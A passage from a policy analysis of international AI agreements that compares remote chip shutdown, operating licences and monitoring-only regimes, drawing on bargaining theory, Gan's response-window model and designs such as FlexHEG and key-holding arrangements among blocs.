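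The state wants four years without a confrontation while it replaces its locked chips. It might promise, even sincerely, to remain a member after the last one is gone, but both sides know in year one that nothing will hold it to that promise in year five. It also has reason to replace the chips faster or in secret, either of which would alarm the key holder more.

Fearon's model gives a condition for when the declining side acts early:

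δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here the conflict is a shutdown and whatever follows it, p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning it this year, and p₂ is its chance next year. The declining side, here the key holder, loses c in a conflict, measured in years' worth of everything in dispute, and δ is how much both sides value next year compared with this one. With δ at 0.9, the left side in the first year of the example is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.06. Even if the key holder lost three years' worth of everything in dispute, the right side would be only 0.03, so the key holder would act.

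Spreading the same replacement over thirteen years, at about six units a year, raises the state's chance of winning by only 0.03 a year. The left side then becomes slightly negative, so an early shutdown is no longer worthwhile, however low its cost. Because each year's shift is small, the state can offset it with concessions. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, identifies large, rapid shifts of power as a feature common to several kinds of commitment problem. Whether a purge provokes an early shutdown may therefore depend more on its pace than on its final size.

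Accepting the locks raises a similar difficulty, because whoever gains control over another state's chips can bargain harder afterwards. Finland faced a comparable problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Sechser uses the same crisis to illustrate how a reputation for giving in can harm a state.

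However, Fearon adds that this kind of war happens only when the two sides cannot split a concession into small steps. States can lock their chips in very small steps. For example, two rivals could each accept locks on 5% of their chips, wait a year, and then add more.

In these models, the key holder is more likely to start a war, because a rising state gains by waiting. However, Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that weak but rising states have also started wars, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A state that is still replacing its chips may not wait until it has finished.

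### The advantage of moving first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether two rational players can frighten each other into an attack that neither wanted. Each fears the other, then fears what the other's fear might lead it to do, and the danger multiplies. Suppose each government starts with a 10% fear that the other will move first, and adds half of the fear it attributes to the other. Its fear rises to 15%, then 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If each adds nine tenths instead, the figure climbs towards 100%.

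Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No sheriff protects them, so neither can trust a truce. In his model, no truce is stable if the advantage of moving first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Suppose the state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it frees its chips before the key holder acts, and a 0.3 chance if the shutdown comes first. Moving first then raises its chance of winning by 0.4. If a conflict would do each side damage worth 0.15 of what is at stake, the combined damage of 0.3 is less than that advantage, and no settlement is stable. If the damage to each side would be 0.25, peace is possible, but only if the state gets between 45% and 55% of the stakes. With the same damage but even odds and no advantage in moving first, any share between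 25% and 75% would keep the peace.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Powell with showing that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem as a large, sudden shift of power, because a side that does not strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

There are good reasons to doubt that this kind of fear would start a conflict by itself. According to Fearon, Powell has argued that Schelling's spiral of fear cannot arise between rational adversaries. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages alone explain wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. Such advantages are more likely to make a dispute over something else harder to settle.

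A hardware purge would also make a very poor surprise attack, because it takes years. The state's quick moves are to connect stored unlicensed chips or to start breaking the locks, perhaps while running on hoarded licences. The key holder only has to stop signing new licences. Mutual fear therefore seems most dangerous late in a crisis, in the days or weeks before the current licences expire.

### Which kind of state the threat would face

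Both sides can claim support from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who contrasted two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the target wants to gain at others' expense and sees mildness as weakness, so firm threats keep the peace. In the spiral model, the target mainly wants to be safe. It takes a threat as evidence of hostility and arms itself, which alarms the state that made the threat. Whether a remote shutdown mechanism prevents a conflict or starts one could therefore depend on what the target state wants.

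What matters most about the target is how much it wants what the agreement forbids. In the game from the previous section, a state that placed little value on winning the AI race stayed in the agreement without any threat. Locking that state's chips would gain the others nothing and might frighten it into a purge. A state that valued winning fairly highly stayed only because of the threat, so the deterrence model fits it better. But other governments must infer from a state's behaviour how much it values winning, and a new chip factory looks much the same whether it is meant to provide jobs, insurance against a shutdown or chips for a forbidden training run.

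Yoder considers this sort of ambiguity a general obstacle to reassurance, because a hostile state can pass off its worst behaviour as concerning some less important matter. Some behaviour would still be informative. Replacement chips spread among banks and hospitals would look more like insurance than a single large training cluster would. Letting inspectors monitor the unlocked chips would be stronger evidence, because a state that wants only to escape a shutdown can accept monitoring, while one planning a forbidden training run has strong reasons to refuse. Refusal would not prove that a state planned such a run, however. Yoder notes that states with compatible goals also hesitate to give reassuring signals when doing so exposes them to more danger.

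Third, the effect of the threat depends on whether the target can become less vulnerable by buying or making other chips. If it can, fear of a shutdown leads it to replace the vulnerable chips; otherwise, that fear may lead it to comply or plead.

The spiral can start without a real switch, even between allies. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, recalls the rumour that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold abroad. The aircraft have no such switch, but they need constant American maintenance, software and intelligence, and dependence of this kind has encouraged European calls for "digital sovereignty". China's reaction to alleged off-switches in American AI chips also suggests that suspicion of a switch can start the spiral.

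### Three responses and what they require

A hardware purge takes a lot of time and money, but it is the least daring option because buying different chips is ordinary commerce unless the agreement forbids it. The expensive part is securing another source of supply. The European Union's Chips Act commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites a forecast that the share will reach 11.7%. ASML's most advanced lithography machines cost up to $380 million each.

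Once a state has another supplier, it can replace its locked chips gradually, since AI chips need replacing every few years anyway and it can buy a different kind next time. This is attractive because, as Powell describes, a state may prefer one large sacrifice that removes a danger to guarding against it forever. For a state with locked chips, guarding means keeping spare computing power and reserves of licences, and perhaps making concessions to the key holder.

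Secret chip production needs most of the same machinery and must also be hidden. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories and large data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for any that are missing. Instead of building a secret factory, a state could move licensed chips to a hidden site and tamper with them, or sabotage a production line so that chips leave the factory with defective locks. But it would need a large number of compromised chips to evade limits on AI development, and an operation that large would be hard to keep secret.

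The project would probably take longer than an open purge and waste money on disguise. It would also require steadier nerves, because until it was finished the state would still rely on licences from the governments it was deceiving. If the plan leaked halfway through, the state could lose the old chips before it had enough new ones.

Force, the third response, could be quick and fairly cheap compared with building a chip industry. A cyberattack on the key holder might take months to prepare, and a missile strike much less time. But the most obvious targets are the wrong ones. If a state destroyed the computers that sign its licences, it would shut down its own chips. To keep them running, it would have to steal the private key or frighten the key holder into signing. Bombing chip factories abroad would not restart the state's chips either, though it could slow a rival's AI programme and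 so reduce what the attacker loses by falling behind.

Military action therefore makes more sense as coercion, or as a way to set a rival back, than as a means of escape. It also takes far more nerve than the other two options, especially against a nuclear-armed key holder. A government might consider it if it believed that a shutdown would leave it defenceless. *Coercion, Survival, and War* makes the related argument that weak states sometimes resist strong ones because giving in would endanger their survival.

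### How the deterrence side replies

Defenders of the threat can first point out that states replace chips slowly. In the worked example, a four-year purge provoked an early shutdown, but a thirteen-year purge did not. Judging by the European figures, the slower pace is probably closer to what most states could manage alone, although a state that already has a large chip industry could go faster.

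However, the lock has to exist first, and Ansari warns that developing and spreading the technology may take about as long as the current concentration of chipmaking lasts. The key holder might then have full leverage only briefly, and the commitment problem makes a brief advantage dangerous.

The state replacing its chips can also choose to replace them more slowly. In Fearon's model, a rising state may gain by limiting its own growth, because doing so can avert an attack. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst, 2010) goes further, arguing that scholars generally overrate the danger of power shifts because rising states have strong incentives to reassure declining ones. An agreement could limit each member to replacing perhaps six units a year instead of twenty, with inspectors counting the new chips. The key holder's power would still run out, but slowly enough that neither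 side would have much reason to force a crisis.

The losses that each side risks by using force also support deterrence. A state that attacks a key holder to save its computing power may lose both the war and the computing power. A key holder that shuts down a complying member early may lose customers. Leaders who weigh these risks soberly would usually rather negotiate, and the theory predicts conflict only when the shift in power outweighs those losses.

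Perhaps the best reply to the escalation argument is that much of it assumes only one side can shut down the other's chips. Kellerman, for example, describes remote disablement as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. Mutual licensing between two blocs would discourage abuse and remove most of the advantage of moving first, because a bloc whose chips have just stopped needs no computing power to refuse to sign licenses for the other side's chips.

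That balance lasts only while both blocs are about equally exposed. If one replaced 20 units a year and the other replaced none, the threat would become one-sided within four years. The bloc that had kept its locked chips would then have a strong reason to act while it still could.

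## The case for monitoring without a shutdown power

If no member can shut down another's chips, none needs to escape a shutdown power or gains by striking before that power stops working. Each member also keeps full use of its computing power. Monitoring should reveal secret forbidden development early enough for the other members to resume their own work before the violator's lead becomes decisive. The time they have to do this is the *response window*. Supporters of this third position have to show that the window is long enough and will remain so as chips accumulate.

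### Checked promises and enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie designed hardware that could enforce an agreement, yet they doubt that enforcement would make it more stable. They compare two kinds of agreement. In a *verification-based agreement*, chips provide proof of how they are used but do not block any use. A state that broke the rules or stopped supplying proof would face retaliation by other means, and the other members would probably stop complying too. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that has not passed safety checks. All or most of the main members would have to sign any change to the rules.

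Enforced rules would slow a state that wanted to leave, because it would have to defeat the restrictions or make new chips without them, and its rivals could use that time to react. But Aarne and Petrie point out that if a state secretly finds a way around the restrictions, its rivals are still bound by them. The rivals need time to unlock their own chips, and if they try to change the rules instead, the cheat can withhold its signature. Under verification, the injured side can drop its own restraint as soon as it learns of the breach, because its chips were never restricted.

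The severity of an escape depends on the method. A firmware flaw might free a very large number of chips at once, whereas tampering frees them one at a time. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable because it keeps the first defector's chance of winning the race closer to one half. They add that even the possibility that one side could escape might make a ruleset unacceptable to important states.

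The argument applies only partly to operating licences because, unlike under a ruleset, a key holder can refuse a licence whatever the chip is doing. If two blocs license each other's chips and one secretly breaks the locks on its own, the other bloc is worse off than under a ruleset, because it can no longer stop its rival's chips but its rival can still stop its own. But a key holder whose own chips carry no foreign lock can respond just as fast as under a monitoring agreement.

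Aarne and Petrie allow one exception. If a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules at scale for a very short time, monitoring alone would be dangerous and locks would be better. If monitoring works almost in real time, the state would have to finish within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Whether a state could finish in time depends on the quality of the monitoring as well as the speed of AI progress. If inspectors need three months to notice a breach, an advance that takes three months is fast enough.

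Aarne and Petrie also worry about how a verification-based agreement would end. Its members would own large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could immediately use for unsafe training methods or uncontrolled deployment. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and expect that a collapse could set off an extremely rapid race. Fear of such a race might help hold the agreement together, but only among governments that share the fear. Locks on the chips would slow the collapse because they would keep working for a while after political support for the agreement had failed.

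### What two proposals would do to a state that leaves

Two detailed proposals rely mainly on inspected sites, and neither would let a departing state simply keep its computing power. The stricter is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

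A member may leave on twelve months' notice, on the same "supreme interests" grounds as under the NPT. During that year it must either hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to outside control or make them permanently inoperable. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, must approve whoever takes control. After leaving, the state remains subject to what the draft calls "protective actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. These begin with sanctions and can extend, as a last resort, to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. The remaining members agree in advance not to treat such actions as provocations.

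On paper, this penalizes withdrawal more than remote shutdown would, because the leaver also loses its factories and cannot get its chips back. But the draft relies on the leaver to dismantle them. A state that is leaving to build a forbidden system has a strong reason to refuse, and if sanctions then failed, the others would have to choose between using sabotage or force and letting it build the system. A remote switch would give them another option to try before they faced that choice.

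The withdrawal article contains no remote shutdown switch. In their notes, Scher and colleagues list three measures that concerned governments could add: killswitches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, licences that several states must approve, and data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. They left all three out of the article, preferring "minimal deterrence methods". However, their article on monitoring would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such clause. When monitoring falls short, it requires the chips' owner to power them off and inspectors to check that they stay off.

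The institute's draft is stricter about chip factories than about chips. Inspectors monitor production starting with the making of memory and logic chips, and a factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Members can normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines requires the consensus of the Executive Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built up a supply chain and then left could keep making them for much longer. The Council may also cap annual chip production to stop members from stockpiling chips for a quick start after they withdraw.

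Under the draft, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. But a surprise inspection requires consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. The other would then depend on its own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft expressly protects.

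The other proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast AI 2027. The new scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power and make their research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

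Plan A combines monitoring with preparations for "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the deal breaks down, because its team wants computing power to keep growing while the deal holds. Here, too, a state that broke away would lose computing power, but so would its rival. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the team considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects. If that is right, better monitoring helps with the smaller problem, because nobody needs inspectors to learn that a government has openly withdrawn.

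The research group Forethought, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that the threat of destruction would be reliable. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late, and the two sides would have to destroy their chip factories as well as their data centres. China would also have little competitive reason to carry out the threat, because the United States could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, and China would probably be left with a smaller share of the world's remaining computing power. Forethought therefore thinks the threat depends on both governments staying convinced that a very fast advance would risk an AI takeover, and a new president might not share that belief. Expiring licences would at least avoid the problem of delay.

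The argument that good monitoring makes a shutdown power unnecessary also depends on monitoring that is far from ready. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman writes that Plan A calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, though the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Friedman adds that the two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

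### How long a monitored pause could last

Even perfect inspectors would be of little use if a country that cheated could catch up before anyone reacted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time there would be to react. In its scenario, two countries pause, one of them six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to make up the six-month lag.

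That figure holds only on the first day of the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and so catches up faster.

Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter the follower at a price both countries would pay. The model gives each country the following payoffs:

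- 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time
- 2.5 for mutual restraint, before the cost of monitoring
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

Cheating that is caught in time leads to an open race, so it stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring would find evidence of cheating an average of m times a month, the chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more intensive monitoring.

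Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The shortest window that both countries are willing to monitor is then 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring (racing = 1) |
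|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The date changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
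|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring is the maximum possible in the game, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a country that cheated any later could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

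The last row matters most for the United States and China if their computing power becomes more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the baseline cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and an agreement between such rivals could at least begin.

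These calibrations are illustrative, and Gan warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs come from values placed on survival and control, and no evidence guides those values. The example also treats the follower passing the paused leader as decisive, even though the leader, restarting on schedule, would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The finding that the response window shrinks while computing power grows is more robust than the dates.

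In this model, a 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive to a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. If the leader wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat within the first twelve-month window, monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 under Gan's formula, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

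The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in Gan's main example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, and no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. Safety research gradually makes racing less deadly, so the pause becomes supportable at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. This is a problem for the third position, because the governments most willing to pause may be the least willing to carry out the threat that protects the pause.

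Plan A's pause is meant to last sixty months, longer than any of the supportable periods in the table. The comparison is loose, since Gan's pause begins at a lower level of AI, when systems can automate machine-learning engineering. Still, in the model, growth in computing power during a pause shortens the response window. The production cap in Scher and colleagues' draft would slow that growth without giving anyone the power to shut down chips. It may be the best available remedy for those who want to rely on monitoring, although it requires both countries to accept limits on their chip industries.

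### Whether removing computing power would buy more time

Defenders of remote shutdown can use the same model. If the response window shrinks because computing power grows, then taking computing power away should lengthen it. Suppose a shutdown stops four fifths of the follower's chips. With computing power doubling every six months, this sets the follower's computing power back about fourteen months. At month 12 of the pause, its catch-up time would rise from 8.6 months to about 12.6. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, its initial catch-up time would rise from 4.4 months to 8.7, which is above the critical window, so an agreement that could never have begun might become possible.

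Milder hardware limits delay the follower much less. Gan finds that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the initial catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. Protecting algorithms can therefore work better than restricting chips against a follower that mostly borrows. (Plan A would presumably speed up diffusion because it makes research transparent.) But Gan assumes that diffusion needs no computing power. A real state needs chips to train models with borrowed methods, so a shutdown might delay it more than these figures suggest.

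Timing limits the benefit. The calculation above assumes that the chips stop on the day the follower breaks away, which is realistic only if the follower withdraws openly when its licences are about to run out. In that case the leader can restart immediately, so it needs the extra months less. A secret advance runs on licensed chips until somebody discovers it. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out five months later, the leader has 3.6 months left to restart. Shutting down four fifths of the follower's chips at that point would give the leader about 6.3 months. The difference would matter to a country that needed several months to restart its own programme.

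Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants to achieve by responding to a withdrawal. Restarting development protects the leader's position but ends the pause. That may satisfy a government that mainly fears falling behind, but not Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the member that leaves rather than race it. A shutdown could stop that member while the others stayed paused.

Fear of a wrongful shutdown also matters here. If it lowered the value of restraint in Gan's game from 2.5 to 2.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the critical window would rise from 6.9 months to 13.6. At month 12, the switch would provide only 12.6 months of catch-up time, which is less than the critical window, so the pause would already have failed. With monitoring alone, it would have lasted until month 18.9.

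## Who can switch off whose chips

How much a loyal member has to fear from remote shutdown depends largely on who controls it. If a rival does, remote shutdown looks like the threat its critics describe. If any friendly government can renew the chips' licences, the threat of shutdown may be too weak to deter anyone, and the agreement has to rely mostly on monitoring. People who disagree about remote shutdown may therefore have different arrangements in mind.

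Engineers have mostly left open the question of who can switch off whose chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and sets sovereignty aside. Ansari notes that several writers have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among independent jurisdictions, but that nobody has designed such a system in detail. The fullest discussion, an appendix by Aarne and Petrie, covers the rules that chips enforce rather than the licences they need to run. This difference matters a great deal when a state leaves an agreement.

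### Five arrangements among three blocs

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, belong to an agreement, and A announces that it is leaving. Two kinds of signature affect A's chips. A licence lets particular chips run for a further period, perhaps a week. An update changes the rules on the chips, possibly including whose signatures they accept.

In the simplest arrangement, B supplies the chips and holds the only key. B can shut down A's or C's chips, but neither can shut down B's. B also signs every update, so it can tighten the restrictions later without asking anyone. If A leaves, B alone decides what happens to A's chips, whereas if B leaves, it keeps its own chips and can shut down everyone else's. The agreement then deters every member except the one that may have the best chance of winning a race. Ansari expects many states to reject this concentration of power.

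Under a mutual veto, each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power. Suppose there are three blocs, A, B and C, and each bloc's chips need licences from both of the others. B or C can then stop A's chips without the other's help, but A can stop theirs too. C could lose the use of its chips because of a quarrel between A and B, which could not happen with only two blocs.

A third option is to let chips run on a licence from any one of several states. Even if A's signature does not count for its own chips, A can keep them running as long as either B or C is willing to license them. And if A got hold of a shipment meant for C, it could license those chips itself, because chips built for C would accept a licence from A or B.

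Updates would need stricter approval than licences here, because otherwise a single friend could sign an update that removed A's locks. Petrie and Aarne allow for this by letting different types of update require different approvers.

In the main design in Aarne and Petrie's appendix, one set of rules applies to all the chips, and all three blocs must sign any change to it. The rules expire, but any two blocs can extend the current version, so one bloc cannot stop the chips by refusing to sign. If two blocs refuse, every chip in the agreement stops, including their own.

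The last option is a vote, where an update passes if *k* of *n* votes support it. Blocking it then takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, not *n* − *k* as Aarne and Petrie write. If two of three votes are enough to pass an update, for example, a single opponent cannot stop it. With three blocs and two votes required, B and C can pass a rule that disables A's chips, whether or not A has left the agreement. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could throttle a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block any change. But a state that didn't know whether it would be in the majority might accept the risk, because the majority could also restrain a rival that became too powerful.

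The table assumes that updates need all three blocs under the mutual veto and under the rule that one licence suffices.

| Arrangement | Who can shut down whom | Who can block an update | When A announces withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B holds the only key | B can shut down A or C; nobody can shut down B | B | B alone decides whether A's chips stop |
| Mutual veto: each bloc needs licences from both others | Any bloc can shut down either of the others | Any bloc | B or C can stop A's chips, and A can stop theirs |
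| A licence from either of the other blocs suffices | Two blocs together can shut down the third | Any bloc | A's chips stop only if B and C both refuse |
| All three sign changes to common rules that expire; any two can extend them | Two blocs together can stop everyone's chips, including their own | Any bloc | B and C can stop A's chips only by refusing an extension, which stops everyone's |
| Two of three sign common rules that expire | Two blocs together can shut down the third, or everyone | Any two blocs | B and C can pass a rule that stops A's chips |

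In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, with at least one of the bodies having no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so there would be no practical way to authorise one chip without authorising them all. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would be a clumsy way to punish A for withdrawing, because the three bodies could stop A's chips only by stopping everyone's. That might make sense if A were close to building something catastrophic, but probably not otherwise.

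Any agreement must also settle what happens to a departing bloc's key. Under the mutual veto, B's and C's chips still need A's signature after A has left. An update could remove A from the list of required signers, but if updates need all three blocs, A can refuse to sign it. The members could agree in advance that B and C may remove A once it has given notice. But a chip can check only signatures, not whether a government has given notice, so B and C could use the same procedure to remove A when it hasn't. Requiring a notice signed with A's key would prevent that abuse, but A could then announce its withdrawal without signing the notice.

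### What happens when the rules expire

In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the device tracks. If the owner does not install a newer update before the current one expires, the device locks down. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Without an expiry date, an owner could ignore an unwelcome rule, or wait until its rivals had installed the rule and then be the only one still able to break it.

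Expiry on its own would turn a failed negotiation into a shutdown. Suppose the current rules end on 31 March, B proposes a stricter limit on training runs, and A rejects it. If nobody gave way and nobody could extend the old rules, every chip in all three blocs would stop on 1 April. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger if one bloc has secretly found a way around its own locks. That bloc could refuse to sign any update, and only its rivals' chips would stop.

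This is why they would let a majority of approvers extend the life of the current version. B and C could keep all the chips running under the old rules while talks continued. A could still block the stricter limit, but it could no longer threaten everyone with a shutdown.

The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to get right. If one signature were enough, A could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. Inspectors could require proof from the chips of which version they were running, but A could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a secure processor that would not sign two conflicting updates or extensions, but they leave the details to further research.

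Requiring two signatures out of three makes this kind of cheating harder but allows extortion. B and C could refuse to extend the rules unless A shared a model or accepted some other demand, and A's signature alone would not keep its chips running. Aarne and Petrie show that two approvers could use the system this way, and add that some people might welcome such leverage as a way to make others share the benefits of AI or take more care over safety. But B and C would also be stopping their own chips, so the threat would be believable only if they depended less on locked chips than A did.

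Adding approvers would make collusion harder, but it would also slow decisions, and the rules could be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver would accept. The appendix therefore assumes a small group of major states and suggests that smaller states could act together as a single approver.

Under this design, if A withdraws, B and C cannot pass an update that stops only A's chips, because they still need A's signature. If they extend the current rules, the extension works on A's chips too. A therefore keeps the computing it had as a member, but its chips still block the forbidden training runs it left to pursue until it breaks the locks or replaces the chips.

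### A guaranteed minimum

A chip whose licence or rules expire need not stop completely. It could fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of things that it will always do whatever the key holders decide. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report, compares this to a bill of rights. It describes two kinds of computing that the baseline could protect:

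- **Small clusters.** A group of chips could run anything if it was too small to be dangerous and its connections to the outside were too slow for it to join a larger cluster.
- **Approved workloads.** Authorities could permanently approve specific tasks, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

If the authorities approved most of the popular models, most chips that serve the public might never need an operating licence. Companies would apply for one mainly to develop new models. A shutdown would then hit A's research much harder than its hospitals or banks, so B and C would have less reason to hesitate before refusing a renewal. Loyal members would also have less to fear from abuse. Aarne and Petrie think states might then accept being outvoted on new rules, and that the agreement might not need a way to extend the old ones. But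 they doubt that a major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

The minimum has to be right from the start, because nobody can reliably make owners install a later correction. This is a serious weakness, since a model that looks safe when the authorities approve it may turn out to be dangerous. States that could approve their own workloads might also use that power to undermine the common rules. The limit on small clusters depends on slow connections hindering large training runs, yet Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far below the frontier, but a state that had left the agreement and held thousands of permitted clusters would have a strong incentive to improve the method.

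### Bargaining power for states that are behind

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the mutual veto would give states that are behind in AI some bargaining power, a benefit that has little to do with preventing withdrawal. These states would not expect to use the veto regularly, but its existence could persuade the leading states to slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie liken the veto to a less explosive version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects.

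A state that is behind has good reason to want such a veto early. If it waits, the leader may become too strong for the other state's military and economic pressure to have much effect. A veto built into the leader's chips would preserve some of that influence. It could also reassure a state that might otherwise use force while it still had the advantage.

The leading state would give up a great deal by accepting a veto. It would probably have more chips to lose, and a weaker rival with few locked chips of its own could use the veto with little fear of retaliation. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise, such as a guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They also describe a veto limited to training runs that advance the frontier or to large new deployments, which would not affect ordinary computing but would be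 harder to implement.

A leading state might still agree to a veto to avoid war or to get something only the other state could supply. It would have much less reason to agree once it was confident of winning without a veto.

### No secret lever

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, came up with the idea behind FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed that several states jointly decide the rules and renew them through regular broadcasts to the chips. The chips would check compliance themselves, so governments would not need to know where each chip was.

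Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, argues that the authorities should be able to stop certain computations even if the owner resists, but only under policies they have openly disclosed. They should have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's AI service, and owners should be able to trust that the mechanism will never spy on them.

An ordinary operating licence fits this condition poorly, because a key holder can shut chips down by staying silent, without giving a reason. A published rule that licences end on a fixed date after a withdrawal would fit better. So would a public record of refusals, but refusals are hard to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that it is harder to prove that no licence was issued than to prove that one was, since the licence itself is proof. If C promised to stop licensing A's chips but secretly continued, B might have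 trouble finding out.

Dalrymple would also let members change the rules for making rules, using "a quorum to change the quorum". One state could then start the scheme alone and admit others later without replacing any chips. Some updates could permanently rule out certain future policies, such as a ban on a particular kind of computing. Both features would help reassure other states, but the state that held the first key would have to give up some of its own power. In their companion report, Aarne and Petrie see little guarantee that those who set the rules would limit themselves in this way. They also doubt that early versions could enforce limits on future updates, because engineers would first have to define a "kill switch" or a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one.

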